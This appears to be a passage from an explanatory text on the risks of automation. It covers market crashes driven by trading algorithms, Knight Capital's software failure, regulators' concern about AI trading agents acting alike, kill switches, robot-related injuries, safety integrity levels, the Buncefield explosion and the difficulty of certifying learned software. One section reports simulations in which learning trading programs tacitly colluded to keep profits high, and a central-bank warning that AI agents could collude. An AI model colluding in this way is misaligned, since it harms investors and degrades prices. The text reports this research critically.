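Hendershott and colleagues studied years when share prices were generally rising, and they left open whether algorithms would help as much in a falling market. Brogaard and colleagues (2018) examined this question in *High frequency trading and extreme price movements*. *High-frequency traders* are firms that use very fast programs and usually hold what they buy only briefly. When a single share's price moved abruptly, these firms on average traded against the move, which helped to steady the price. When several shares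 moved abruptly at once, the firms added to the pressure, so investors cannot count on them to steady prices in a general fall. The researchers found little evidence that the firms had caused the moves.

### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by 22.6%, still its largest one-day percentage fall. Many people blamed *portfolio insurance*, a rule by which a fund sells shares as prices fall so that its total value stays above a chosen floor.

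Suppose a fund has $100 million and wants to keep at least $80 million. Under one simple version of the rule, the fund holds shares worth three times the gap between its value and that minimum, so it has $60 million in shares and $40 million in cash. If share prices fall by 10%, the fund is worth $94 million, and $54 million of that is in shares. The gap is now $14 million, which allows only $42 million in shares, so the fund sells $12 million of them. It then has less to lose if prices keep falling.

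This works for one fund because other investors will buy $12 million of shares at about the current price. It works much less well when many funds sell together. Suppose each 1% fall triggers sales that push prices down by another *k* per cent, which trigger further sales, and so on. An initial fall of *d* then grows to

*d* + *kd* + *k*²*d* + … = *d* / (1 – *k*)

If *k* is 0.25, a fall of 6% becomes 8%. If three times as much money follows the rule and *k* rises to 0.75, the same fall becomes 24%. The rule's contribution grows from 2 percentage points to 18. No fund would notice this from its own results in quiet years, because each fund's sales are small.

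A presidential task force led by Nicholas Brady reported in January 1988 that funds with $60–90 billion in shares were using portfolio insurance. Prices fell by about 10% in the three days before the crash, and the funds' rules called for at least $12 billion of sales in response, but the funds had sold less than $4 billion. Other traders could guess that more sales were coming and had a reason to sell first. On the Monday of the crash, portfolio insurers sold about $4 billion of *futures*, contracts whose value follows a share index, and three of them sold almost $2 billion of shares. Traders who bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares spread the fall from the futures market to the stock market.

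The economist Richard Roll objected that share prices fell almost everywhere that month, by more than 20% in 19 of the 23 countries he examined. Portfolio insurance was rare outside the United States, yet most other markets fell further than the American one, measured in their own currencies. Portfolio insurers also sold well under 1% of all American shares by value, which seems too little to cause such a fall.

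Gennotte and Leland (1990) explained how small sales could still matter. If investors don't know that a mechanical rule is behind the selling, they may assume that the sellers have bad news and offer lower prices. Hayne Leland had helped to invent portfolio insurance, so he had an interest in the debate, but the theory is unfavourable to his invention. Roll's evidence makes it unlikely that portfolio insurance started the crash, though it may well have made the American fall faster and deeper. The danger also came more from investors following the same rule than from computers, because traders in Chicago still executed the futures orders by shouting to one another.

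### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

By 2010 programs executed most of these orders, and a similar spiral took minutes. American share prices were already falling on 6 May that year because of worries about Greece's debts. At 2:42 p.m. the Dow was down about 3.9%, and it fell roughly another 5.5% in the next five minutes, according to Senate testimony by Schapiro (2010), then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading. Prices then recovered most of that second fall within about 20 minutes.

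The SEC and the CFTC, which regulates futures trading, published their staff's account that September in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it already owned. Its algorithm aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume. The algorithm took no account of price or time, as WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains. It finished the sale in about 20 minutes, whereas a sale of similar size earlier that year had taken more than five hours.

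The algorithm sold faster when volume was high, as if high volume meant plenty of buyers, but much of the volume came from high-frequency traders passing the same contracts to one another. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total, while adding only about 200 to their holdings, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. If such trading doubles the volume from 50,000 contracts a minute to 100,000, an algorithm set to sell 9% of volume sells 9,000 a minute instead of 4,500, even if no more people want to own them.

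Meanwhile, standing orders to buy the futures fell from $6 billion at the start of the day to $58 million. Many market makers' systems had automatically paused trading when prices moved abruptly. Pausing protects a firm from trading on false data, but when many firms pause together, investors who need to sell have almost no buyers.

Some orders then met *stub quotes*, placeholder prices that market makers post when they have to quote something but do not want to trade. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. TraderPlanet quotes the regulators' finding that over 20,000 trades took place at prices more than 60% away from those moments earlier. The exchanges cancelled these trades, but someone who had sold at half the earlier price got nothing back, because a 50% loss was below the 60% cut-off.

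At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard stopped trading in the futures for five seconds. Their price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise. The fund company's algorithm had sold only about 35,000 contracts by then and sold the other 40,000 over the next few minutes, while prices were recovering, so the size of the sale alone cannot explain the crash.

CME, the exchange where the futures traded, disputed the emphasis on this one seller. It pointed out that 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume, and less than 9% of the volume while the algorithm was running. This defence is weaker than it sounds, because the volume counted the same contracts many times as they changed hands.

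*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko et al., 2017) used records that identified each trading account. The 16 accounts it classed as high-frequency traders did almost a third of the day's trading but rarely held more than 3,000 contracts, 4% of what the fund company was selling, so they could not have absorbed the sale. They traded in much the same way during the crash as on the days before. The paper concluded that they did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the available orders before slower traders could.

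Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, said in *Crash Cart* (2010) that the crash had "no one culprit". Five years later, American authorities charged a London-based trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to it by placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and to placing such orders, but researchers still disagree about how much he affected prices that day. Even with a record of every trade, investigators took years to identify someone they considered a contributor, and there is still no agreed cause.

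### Knight Capital

In the summer of 2012 a faulty program nearly destroyed the firm that owned it. Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault back nine years:

- In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg, but left its code in the program that sent orders to exchanges.
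- In 2005 it moved the code that counted completed trades and told Power Peg when to stop. It did not test Power Peg again.
- In July 2012 it began installing new code on its eight servers. The new code reused the signal that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked.
- On 1 August customers' orders carrying that signal reached the eighth server. Power Peg started up and kept trading, because nothing told it that the orders were complete.

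Knight's server had 212 customer orders to fill. In 45 minutes it traded 397 million shares, and the firm lost over $460 million. The unwanted trades went through an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at that limit would have acted almost at once.

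Staff could have caught the error before the market opened, because Knight's systems sent them 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg. Nobody acted on the emails, partly because Knight had not designed them as alerts. When the trouble began, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started Power Peg on those too.

Knight's owners bore most of this loss, whereas in many of the earlier cases the harm fell mostly on other people. The owners had to give up most of the company to investors who rescued it with $400 million, and it merged with a rival the following year. The SEC also imposed a $12 million penalty. Some other traders got worse prices, since 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight was doing over half the trading in them. But others got better prices, and much of what Knight lost went to whoever was on the other side of its trades, so the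 cost to society was much smaller than $460 million.

Knight lacked a control that would have cost very little, even though a firm that pays for its own failures has a strong reason to prevent them. SEC investigators found that Knight's reviews had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, and did not cover what would happen if the order program malfunctioned. Knight seems to have overlooked the risk, much as Boeing did with the 737 MAX, and making firms pay for their failures does little to prevent the ones they have not thought of.

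### The race for speed

High-frequency traders spend heavily to be slightly faster than one another. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) examined one reason in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*. Futures on the S&P 500 index trade in Chicago, and a fund that holds the shares in that index trades in New York. When the price changes in one city, the first trader to reach the other can trade at the old price and make an almost certain profit. These opportunities typically lasted 97 thousandths of a second in 2005 and only 7 by 2011, but the profit on each hardly changed, despite the spending on speed. One company spent about $300 million on a straighter cable between the two cities, which cut three thousandths of a second from the round trip.

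Suppose two firms compete for $10 million a year in such profits, and a faster connection costs $4 million a year. If only one firm buys it, that firm gets all the profits. Otherwise, they share the profits equally.

| | Other firm doesn't invest | Other firm invests |
|---|---|---|
| Firm doesn't invest | $5m | $0 |
| Firm invests | $6m | $1m |

Each firm earns more by investing, whatever the other does, so both keep investing. Each earns $1 million, although each would earn $5 million if neither invested. Economists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

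Investors pay for races between high-speed traders through wider spreads, because market makers expect to lose money whenever a faster trader catches an out-of-date price. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) measured this cost in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, using London Stock Exchange records that included failed attempts to trade and so showed who lost each race as well as who won. There was about one race a minute in the shares of each of the 100 largest companies, and races most commonly lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races made up about a fifth of all trading, and six firms accounted for over 80% of the wins and losses.

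The average race was worth very little, but together the races cost investors about 0.005% of what they traded, or $5 on a $100,000 trade. Removing them would cut the cost of liquidity by 17%. The researchers estimate that such races are worth about $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide, though this extrapolates from 43 days of trading in one city. The result is compatible with that of Hendershott and colleagues, because algorithms can make trading cheaper than it was with people and still leave it more expensive than it needs to be.

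The race may also discourage safety checks. If a check on each order takes five millionths of a second, a firm that is the only one to add it will lose many races. A rule that makes every firm check its orders removes most of that disadvantage. The SEC adopted such a rule in 2010, and Knight was the first firm punished for breaking it.

Budish and colleagues propose a different remedy, replacing continuous trading with auctions held, for example, every tenth of a second. Orders that arrived during the interval would trade together at one price. A firm a ten-thousandth of a second faster than its rivals would then benefit only from news that arrived in the last ten-thousandth of a second before an auction, which is 0.1% of the time. Exchanges have little reason to adopt these auctions, because they earn money by selling fast connections.

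### AI models that act alike

Funds that used portfolio insurance sold together because they followed similar rules. Regulators now worry that AI models could have the same effect. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) describes how many firms using the same few models, or training their own on the same data, may buy the same assets and then sell them at the same time in a crisis. Firms that trade with borrowed money might have to sell quickly, which would lower prices and force others to sell. Each firm might manage its own risk well without considering what happens when the others act the same way.

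The Bank also considered how AI could make markets steadier. With better risk management, fewer firms might have to sell in a hurry, and investments tailored to each client could make investors less alike. But about half of the firms in its 2024 survey said they only partly understood the AI they used, so many may not know how closely their models resemble their competitors'.

The danger is still mostly a forecast, as Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told Parliament in October 2025 (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, had listed similar behaviour by AI-driven traders as a possible weakness. Its October 2025 report found that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring how firms use AI. In April 2026 Sarah Breeden, the Bank's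 deputy governor for financial stability, wrote in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that threatened the whole system, but that the risk could grow quickly.

The use of AI agents is growing. In a survey that the Bank and another British regulator published in October 2026, 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed them, though the firms are not a representative sample. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), these agents mostly supported decisions that people made and carried out. But a person who always follows an agent's advice adds little variety to the decisions.

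Regulators saw investors amplify price moves by selling together in 2026, but have not attributed this to AI models. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) describes hedge funds that borrow heavily and follow similar strategies in several countries' government bonds. Market contacts suggested that these funds' sales had helped to push up French borrowing costs, though the effect on other countries was limited. In July, investors who had borrowed to buy shares in AI companies deepened a fall in those shares by selling, according to The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns*. The article gives no indication that AI made those trades.

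The evidence about AI traders comes from simulations and is mixed. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) ran a classic experiment on language models in which each trader has some private information and can see what others did. The models followed the crowd less often than people had. But they could be led to follow it when the researchers explicitly told them to maximise profit.

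This is only partly reassuring, because an experiment on following the crowd does not measure whether copies of one model would act alike without reacting to each other. If they all receive the same news and interpret it in the same way, they will sell together even if none of them responds to the others' trades. In the formula for portfolio insurance, this would raise *k*.

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) describes a different problem. In a simulated market, programs that learned by trial and error came to trade less aggressively against one another and kept profits high, without communicating or being told to cooperate. Prices became less informative as a result. The programs were much simpler than current AI agents, and a real market has far more participants, so the size of the effect is uncertain. In November 2026, Hall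 warned that AI trading agents could collude as well as amplify volatility (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The Bank of England is working with foreign counterparts on its own simulations to learn when AI agents would trade alike.

### Circuit breakers and kill switches

A *circuit breaker* stops trading in a share or a whole market when prices move too far too fast. A *kill switch* stops the orders of one firm or one program.

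After the flash crash, American regulators introduced five-minute halts for any large company's shares that moved 10% within five minutes. They later extended the halts to more shares and banned stub quotes, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC bans stub quotes blamed for flash-crash losses*. The five-second pause in 2010 probably helped, but buyers might have returned at that moment anyway. One recovery can't prove that halts work, although the pause is often cited as proof.

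In *How effective are trading pauses?*, Hautsch and Horvath (2019) compared shares that had pauses with similar shares that did not. Pauses interrupted price trends and helped traders find a new price, but prices moved more and spreads were wider afterwards. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times, often in funds that hold a basket of shares. Traders struggled to value a fund when some of its shares had stopped trading.

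Market-wide trading halts also have a mixed record. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market hit both limits on the first day and again three days later, when trading lasted less than half an hour. Regulators then abandoned the rule. Investors who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it starts, which can bring it on sooner. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows in a theoretical model that prices can become more volatile as they approach the limit. China's two limits were so close together that the first pause may have served mainly as a warning to sell before the market closed.

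The American limits are further apart, with a 15-minute pause after a 7% fall and another after 13%. The first limit stopped trading on four days in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. On three of those days the S&P 500 closed lower than it had been at the halt, but it never reached the second limit. These results are equally consistent with the pauses having prevented panic or having made no difference.

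The case for kill switches is simpler, because a firm that is trading by mistake should stop. Knight already had an automatic shutdown for some of one trading group's strategies, but none for the program that failed. Partial controls can still prevent a lot of harm. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order for $444 billion. The bank's automated controls blocked $255 billion of it and let the rest through to an algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. European share prices fell briefly, and British regulators fined the bank £61.6 million.

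The Bank of England is exploring kill switches for AI trading, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026). The Bank's Sarah Breeden told a conference in June that having a person approve everything an agent does was "unlikely to be realistic", as FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* reported. Modern trading is so fast that a kill switch would usually have to be automatic.

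Switching off one faulty program does little harm to a market. But if dozens of firms use the same model, their programs may all be switched off within the same second. That could stop a collapse if the agents are selling, but if they are market makers it would remove the buyers, as the automatic pauses did in 2010. A regulator would need to know which kind it was switching off. Breeden's April letter also mentions designing agents' objectives to take account of the public interest before a crisis starts. The Bank's simulations could explore how to do this. But a firm whose agents hold back from selling would lose money to firms whose agents do not, so few would adopt such objectives unless everyone had to.

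## Robots and automatic protection in industry

Factories and warehouses automate for safety in two main ways. They give dangerous tasks to robots, so fewer people are near them, and they install equipment that shuts down a process before it overflows, overheats or explodes. Robots mainly affect common injuries, which researchers can count. Shutdown equipment is meant to prevent disasters that a site may never have had.

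### Industrial robots and injuries

*Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* (Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues, 2022) studied injury records from American workplaces between 2005 and 2011. OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, collected them from about 80,000 employers a year, mostly in dangerous industries. Because the records don't show which workplaces had robots, the study estimated each local area's exposure to robots from its mix of industries in 1990 and the number of robots each industry later used nationally. An area with many car factories, for example, counted as highly exposed.

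An industry might buy robots while also changing something else that affects injuries. To reduce this problem, the researchers predicted American robot use from robot use in the same industries in nine European countries, which should reflect improvements in robots rather than American conditions. They also found that injuries had not already been falling faster in the late 1990s in areas that gained more robots after 2005.

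An extra 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers reduced injuries by about 1.2 a year per 100 full-time workers, or 16% of the average. The reduction in manufacturing was 28%. But the number of robots rose by only 0.37 per 1,000 workers over the period, which implies that robots reduced injuries by about 5%. A 2025 study of Chinese cities, which VoxDev describes, also found that robots made workplaces safer.

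The American study found no significant effect on injuries that kept people off work, the most serious kind it measured. Injury rates also leave out the workers that robots replace. If a robot takes over the most dangerous job in a factory and the firm dismisses the person who did it, the rate falls, but that person may be worse off.

Gihleb and colleagues found signs of such harm outside the workplace. The same increase in robots raised deaths from drug and alcohol abuse by about 10% but had no significant effect on suicides. People also reported half a day more of poor mental health each month. The researchers attribute the harm to lost work and the fear of losing it. In Germany, where robots caused few job losses, they found less disability among workers exposed to robots and no significant effect on mental health. The harm may therefore depend more on what happens to displaced workers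 than on the robots.

This harm could be large enough to cancel the gain. Gihleb and colleagues estimate that the robots added between 2005 and 2011 saved $11.7 billion in injury costs, equivalent to about 1,170 lives at $10 million each. Their results also imply that those robots raised drug and alcohol deaths by about 3%. Overdoses alone killed about 41,000 Americans in 2011, and 3% of that is over 1,200. Both estimates are rough. The savings estimate applies a result from dangerous workplaces to all American workers. The 3% is uncertain because the paper gives an average of 391 drug and alcohol deaths per 100,000 people, which can't be a yearly rate because it would be nearly half of all American deaths. If the researchers only scaled that figure wrongly, the percentage would still hold.

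### Injuries in robotic warehouses

Warehouse robots leave more of the physical work to people. In many Amazon warehouses, robots carry shelves to workers, who stand at a station and pick out the items customers have ordered. Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, found that robotic warehouses had 40% fewer severe injuries than conventional ones but 77% more non-severe injuries. Severe injuries, such as broken bones, caused people to miss work, while non-severe ones, such as strains, often led to lighter duties but no time off.

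The researchers suggest that robots remove the heavy lifting and long walks but make the remaining work faster and more repetitive. Carrier Management (2020) cites a report that Amazon expected workers to handle about 100 items an hour in traditional warehouses and up to 400 in robotic ones. According to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025), non-severe injuries increased most in busy periods such as Amazon's Prime Day sales. This supports the researchers' explanation, because the robots were there all year but the pressure on workers rose in those periods.

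Older machines such as conveyor belts can also limit workers' control over their work. Kowalski (2025), in *Unfulfilled*, surveyed more than 1,500 workers at 16 warehouses of one American retailer. Those who worked with robots reported less control over decisions and lower job satisfaction than those who pulled carts by hand, but about the same levels of both as those who worked with conveyor belts.

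Whether the robots reduce harm overall depends on how much worse a severe injury is than a non-severe one. Suppose a conventional warehouse has five injuries of each kind per 100 workers a year. A robotic one would have three severe injuries and about nine non-severe ones, raising the total from ten to twelve. But if a severe injury does five times as much harm, total harm would fall by about a fifth. When both kinds of injury are equally common to begin with, robots reduce total harm if a severe injury is at least twice as bad as a non-severe one.

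The result also depends on whether injuries are counted per worker or per item. If a worker picks twice as many items an hour and has 77% more non-severe injuries a year, the number of these injuries per item falls by about 12%. A retailer could then truthfully claim fewer injuries per item even though its workers were injured more often.

Some of the shift from severe to non-severe injuries may also come from firms moving injured workers to lighter duties. If a firm gives someone with a bad back a desk job instead of a week off, the injury counts as non-severe, even though it is just as serious. The Nation (2024) reports that 5.1 of every 100 Amazon employees had an injury that led to light duty, compared with 1.6 in the rest of the warehouse industry. Amazon replied that the categories are subjective and that competitors report their injuries under different codes.

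OnLabor's *Amazon's Approach to Robotics Is Seriously Injuring Warehouse Workers* cites a union figure of 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at Amazon's robotic sites in 2019, 54% more than at its other sites. But the unions count injuries that lead to light duty as serious, so their figure can rise even when fewer people miss work.

More recent figures do not show whether the pattern has lasted. Amazon says that the rate of all recorded injuries in its American warehousing operations fell by 16% in 2025, while the rate of injuries requiring time off work stayed flat after a large fall in earlier years. The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, found in *Failure to Deliver* (2025) that Amazon's serious injury rate in 2024 was nearly twice that of other warehouses. Neither source compares robotic sites with conventional ones. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million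 Robots* (2026) notes that Amazon's worldwide figures do not make this comparison either.

Robots can also injure people directly. CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* describes how a driverless forklift killed a worker at a water-bottling company in Washington State. The forklift had sensors designed to stop it when they detected a person in its path. A firm that relies on such sensors needs to know how often they will fail.

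### Grading automatic shutdown

A *safety instrumented system* is automatic equipment that brings a process to a safe state when something goes wrong. It has three parts: a sensor that detects the danger, a logic unit that determines whether to act, and a device that acts, such as a valve that shuts off the flow into a tank. Most of the time the system only monitors the process. Engineers call an occasion when it has to act a *demand*.

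An international standard, IEC 61508, grades these systems by how likely they are to fail on a demand. It has four *safety integrity levels* (SILs):

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

These ranges apply to systems that face a demand no more than once a year. For systems that act more often or continuously, the standard uses failures per hour.

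A waiting system can break without anyone noticing, so its grade depends on how often people test it. If hidden faults occur at a yearly rate λ and a test every *T* years finds and repairs them, a fault lasts half the interval on average, and

average probability of failure on demand ≈ λ*T* / 2

A switch that breaks once in 50 years has a failure rate (λ) of 0.02 per year. It would fail on about 1 demand in 100 if the firm tested it every year, and on about 1 in 20 if the firm tested it only every five years.

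Such a safeguard could help the firm in the running example, which cannot tell whether the yearly chance of its large failure is below 2.6%. Suppose the firm adds a separate system that detects the shared fault and contains it nine times out of ten, roughly the weakest performance that SIL 1 allows. Leaving aside the cost of the safeguard, the firm could then tolerate a 26% yearly chance of the fault. Ruling out a higher chance with 95% confidence would take ten years without the fault, instead of 115.

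The firm can also test the safeguard whenever it likes by simulating the fault. By the rule of three, 30 realistic tests without a failure would show that the safeguard fails less than one time in ten. The tests would not show this if a real fault could also disable the safeguard, or could take a form the firm had not thought to simulate.

### Two safeguards with a shared weakness

A site that needs more protection can install two safeguards, or *channels*, either of which can stop the process. If each fails once in 100 demands and their failures are independent, they fail together once in 10,000. But a single cause, such as a bad batch of parts or a mistake by a technician who services both, can disable them together.

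Engineers often estimate this with the *beta factor*, β, the share of each channel's failures that come from a shared cause. If each channel fails with probability *p*, the chance that both fail is roughly

β*p* + [(1 – β)*p*]²

With a *p* of 0.01 and a β of 5%, the first term is 0.0005 and the second is about 0.0001. The two channels therefore fail together about 6 times in 10,000, six times as often as they would if they were independent.

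Adding a third identical channel would barely help. Independent failures would almost never disable all three channels, but shared failures would still do so 5 times in 10,000. Cutting β to 1% would help more, because two channels would then fail together only about 2 times in 10,000. A site might achieve this by using different kinds of sensor from different makers, maintained by different people.

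### Buncefield

On the evening of 10 December 2005, petrol began to flow through a pipeline into Tank 912 at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London. The tank had two devices to prevent an overflow. A gauge showed the petrol level on a control room screen and could set off three alarms as the level rose. A separate switch was meant to close the valves automatically if the petrol rose past all three alarm levels.

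At 3:05 the next morning the gauge stuck, and the level on the screen stopped changing while the tank continued to fill. All three alarms depended on the gauge, so none sounded. The switch did not work either. By 5:37 petrol was spilling from vents in the roof, and it formed a cloud of vapour about 360 metres across. Tanker drivers and members of the public saw the cloud and alerted the staff. At 6:01 someone pressed the fire alarm, which started a water pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the vapour. The explosion injured more than 40 people, and the fire lasted five days. Nobody was killed, but the nearby industrial estate would have been much busier on a weekday.

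The Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the official report by Britain's safety and environmental regulators, explains why neither device worked. The switch had a lever for testing it, and a padlock was meant to hold the lever in its working position. The manufacturer did not make this clear to the contractor who installed the switch. The contractor's staff apparently thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering, and left it off. Tests of the switch were supposed to reveal hidden faults, but they created one, because without the padlock the lever could afterwards stay in, or fall into, a position that disabled the switch.

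The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, about once a week. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle. At other times they called the same contractor, who never found the cause. They did not record the failures in the defect log, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge stuck. Each failure was easy to fix, so it could seem minor to whoever was on shift.

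Supervisors relied on the alarms partly because they had little other information. Operators elsewhere controlled the pipeline, and shortly before the explosion its flow rate rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without the supervisors' knowledge. Their screen could show only one tank in full at a time, and the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of windows. An emergency stop button on the screen had never been connected. The supervisors worked 12-hour shifts, and with overtime some worked 84 hours in a week.

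According to the European Commission Joint Research Centre, the software could compare a tank's expected and actual movement and raise an alarm if they differed, but nobody had set this up correctly for Tank 912. The official report attributes a similar alarm to later versions of the system.

Different faults disabled the gauge and the switch, but the same contractor looked after both, and the same managers oversaw the contractor. The Competent Authority notes that each device's unreliability made the site more dependent on the other. Managers did not consider the combined effect of the two weaknesses. A calculation that treated the devices as independent would have greatly overestimated the tank's safety.

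Even a working switch might not have been enough. A gauge that sticks weekly does so about 50 times a year. If one in ten of those failures would have led to an overflow without the switch, the switch would have been needed about five times a year. If it failed one time in 100, the tank would still have overflowed about once every 20 years.

HSE's *Buncefield response* says that courts convicted five companies and ordered them to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs. The trial judge said the failings had more to do with slackness and complacency than with cost-cutting. As at Knight Capital, penalties may do little to prevent a failure that managers do not realise is likely. In its *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites*, the board that investigated the explosion called for more reliable automatic protection against overfilling, separate from the gauge.

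### Whether some accidents are unavoidable

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are *complex*, which means that their parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot easily see. They are also *tightly coupled*, which means that a problem spreads quickly and leaves little time to step in. A nuclear plant has both properties, whereas a university is complex but loosely coupled, because a problem in one department can usually wait a few days.

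Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators thought it meant the valve was shut. They concluded from another instrument that the reactor had too much water, so they reduced the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Each fault was manageable on its own, but together they misled the operators about what was happening.

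Perrow warned that adding safeguards can make a system more complex and so create new ways for it to fail. He also thought such systems make conflicting demands on an organisation, because their complexity requires people on the spot who can improvise, while their tight coupling requires strict central control.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, replied that some organisations do both. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity supply, where serious accidents were rare despite constant danger. A carrier's crew normally follows a strict hierarchy, but even a junior sailor can stop a landing if something looks wrong. Several people check the same thing, crews train constantly, and officers reward people for reporting their own mistakes. At Buncefield, by contrast, the manager did not hear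 about a fault that occurred weekly.

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. No accidental nuclear war had occurred, which seemed to support the Berkeley group. But he found many near misses and a tendency to cover up or explain away mistakes, and concluded that Perrow's theory fitted better. One could also object that a carrier may be less tightly coupled than a reactor, because its crew can often delay a landing, whereas reactor operators cannot pause a problem until they understand it.

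Both theories are hard to disprove. Perrow does not say how often the accidents he calls unavoidable should happen, so 30 safe years at a plant do not refute him. Supporters of the Berkeley group can always say after an accident that the organisation was not highly reliable. A firm deciding whether to deploy a system would also find an estimate of frequency more useful than the word "unavoidable", since an accident expected once in 10,000 years may be acceptable.

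The gauge at Buncefield had given repeated warnings and the faults were simple to fix, so the accident was not a normal accident in Perrow's sense. The official report says it identified nothing new about preventing major accidents. The flash crash of 2010 is a better example of a normal accident, since many of the programs involved worked as their designers intended. An organisation that blames complexity for an accident should first have to show that it had fixed the faults it knew about.

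### Why learned software is hard to certify

Before relying on a safeguard, a well-run plant asks how often it will fail, what else could disable it and when someone will test it. Engineers often combine the answers in a *layers of protection analysis*. Suppose a tank would overfill once in ten years without any safeguards. If an operator who hears an alarm fails to act one time in ten, and an automatic shutdown fails one time in 100, the tank overflows once in

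10 × 10 × 100 = 10,000 years

Engineers may count a layer of protection only if it does not depend on whatever has already failed. At Buncefield, the alarms and the supervisors who relied on them depended on the gauge, so in analysing a stuck gauge, engineers should have counted only the switch.

Software does not wear out as hardware does, so IEC 61508 sets rules for how developers specify, write, review and test it, with stricter rules at higher safety integrity levels.

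These rules are hard to apply to software that learns from examples. Nobody can write a complete specification of what a person looks like to a camera, so reviewers have nothing exact to compare the program with. They also can't trace a decision to a particular line of code, as they can with ordinary software. If the developer retrains the program, it may lose abilities it had when it passed its tests.

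A firm could instead try to measure the failure rate directly. By the rule of three, 3,000 independent demands without a failure would show with 95% confidence that a program fails less than once in 1,000 demands, which is the minimum for SIL 3. A simulator could run that many in a day, but making the tests represent real use is harder. Testing with 3,000 pictures of people in daylight would provide little evidence of how the program performs in fog, which could stop every vehicle in a fleet from detecting people on the same morning.

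Standards bodies have started to address the use of AI in safety systems. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 report from two international standards bodies, divides AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards can cover the first, the second needs additional methods, and no known methods are sufficient for the third. The report is only guidance, but the same bodies have been working on a specification, TS 22440, that would set requirements. For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024, calls for developers to argue that their data, tests and monitoring make an AI component safe enough. A regulator would find such an argument harder to check than a failure rate.

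A firm can let learned software run a process and leave the emergency shutdown to a simpler system. For instance, a learned program could steer a crane while an ordinary switch cuts the power if the load moves too close to people. The firm can state a failure rate for the switch even if it has none for the program. The Therac-25's manufacturer eventually did something similar by adding locks that worked independently of the software.

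This approach works only if a simple measurement can reveal the danger and stopping is safe. If a program misreads a scan, no simple measurement can reveal the mistake. Closing its valves makes a fuel tank safe, but a driverless taxi that stops in the middle lane of a ring road puts its passengers in danger.

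## Whether the gains justify the risks

Airlines, brokers and factories all accepted automated systems whose failures they could not fully predict. The results were mostly good in aviation and more mixed elsewhere, so past experience cannot settle whether a particular deployment is justified. It helps to set out the case for deployment as an argument with five premises:

1. The system causes less expected harm than the people who would otherwise do the task.
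2. The comparison counts every important harm.
3. The people exposed to the risk share in the gains or have consented.
4. The worst failure is limited in size, or the organisation can reverse it.
5. No available alternative is better, including automating only part of the task.

### What follows if a premise is false

Some objections defeat a deployment, while others only limit its size or attach conditions to it.

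A system that is expected to cause more harm than people do can no longer be justified on safety grounds. The firm in the running example could still make a net gain by deploying one, because it saves on operating costs. That might be acceptable if the people at risk received the savings, for example as lower fares, and agreed to the exchange. It is hard to justify if the owners keep the savings and other people suffer the harm.

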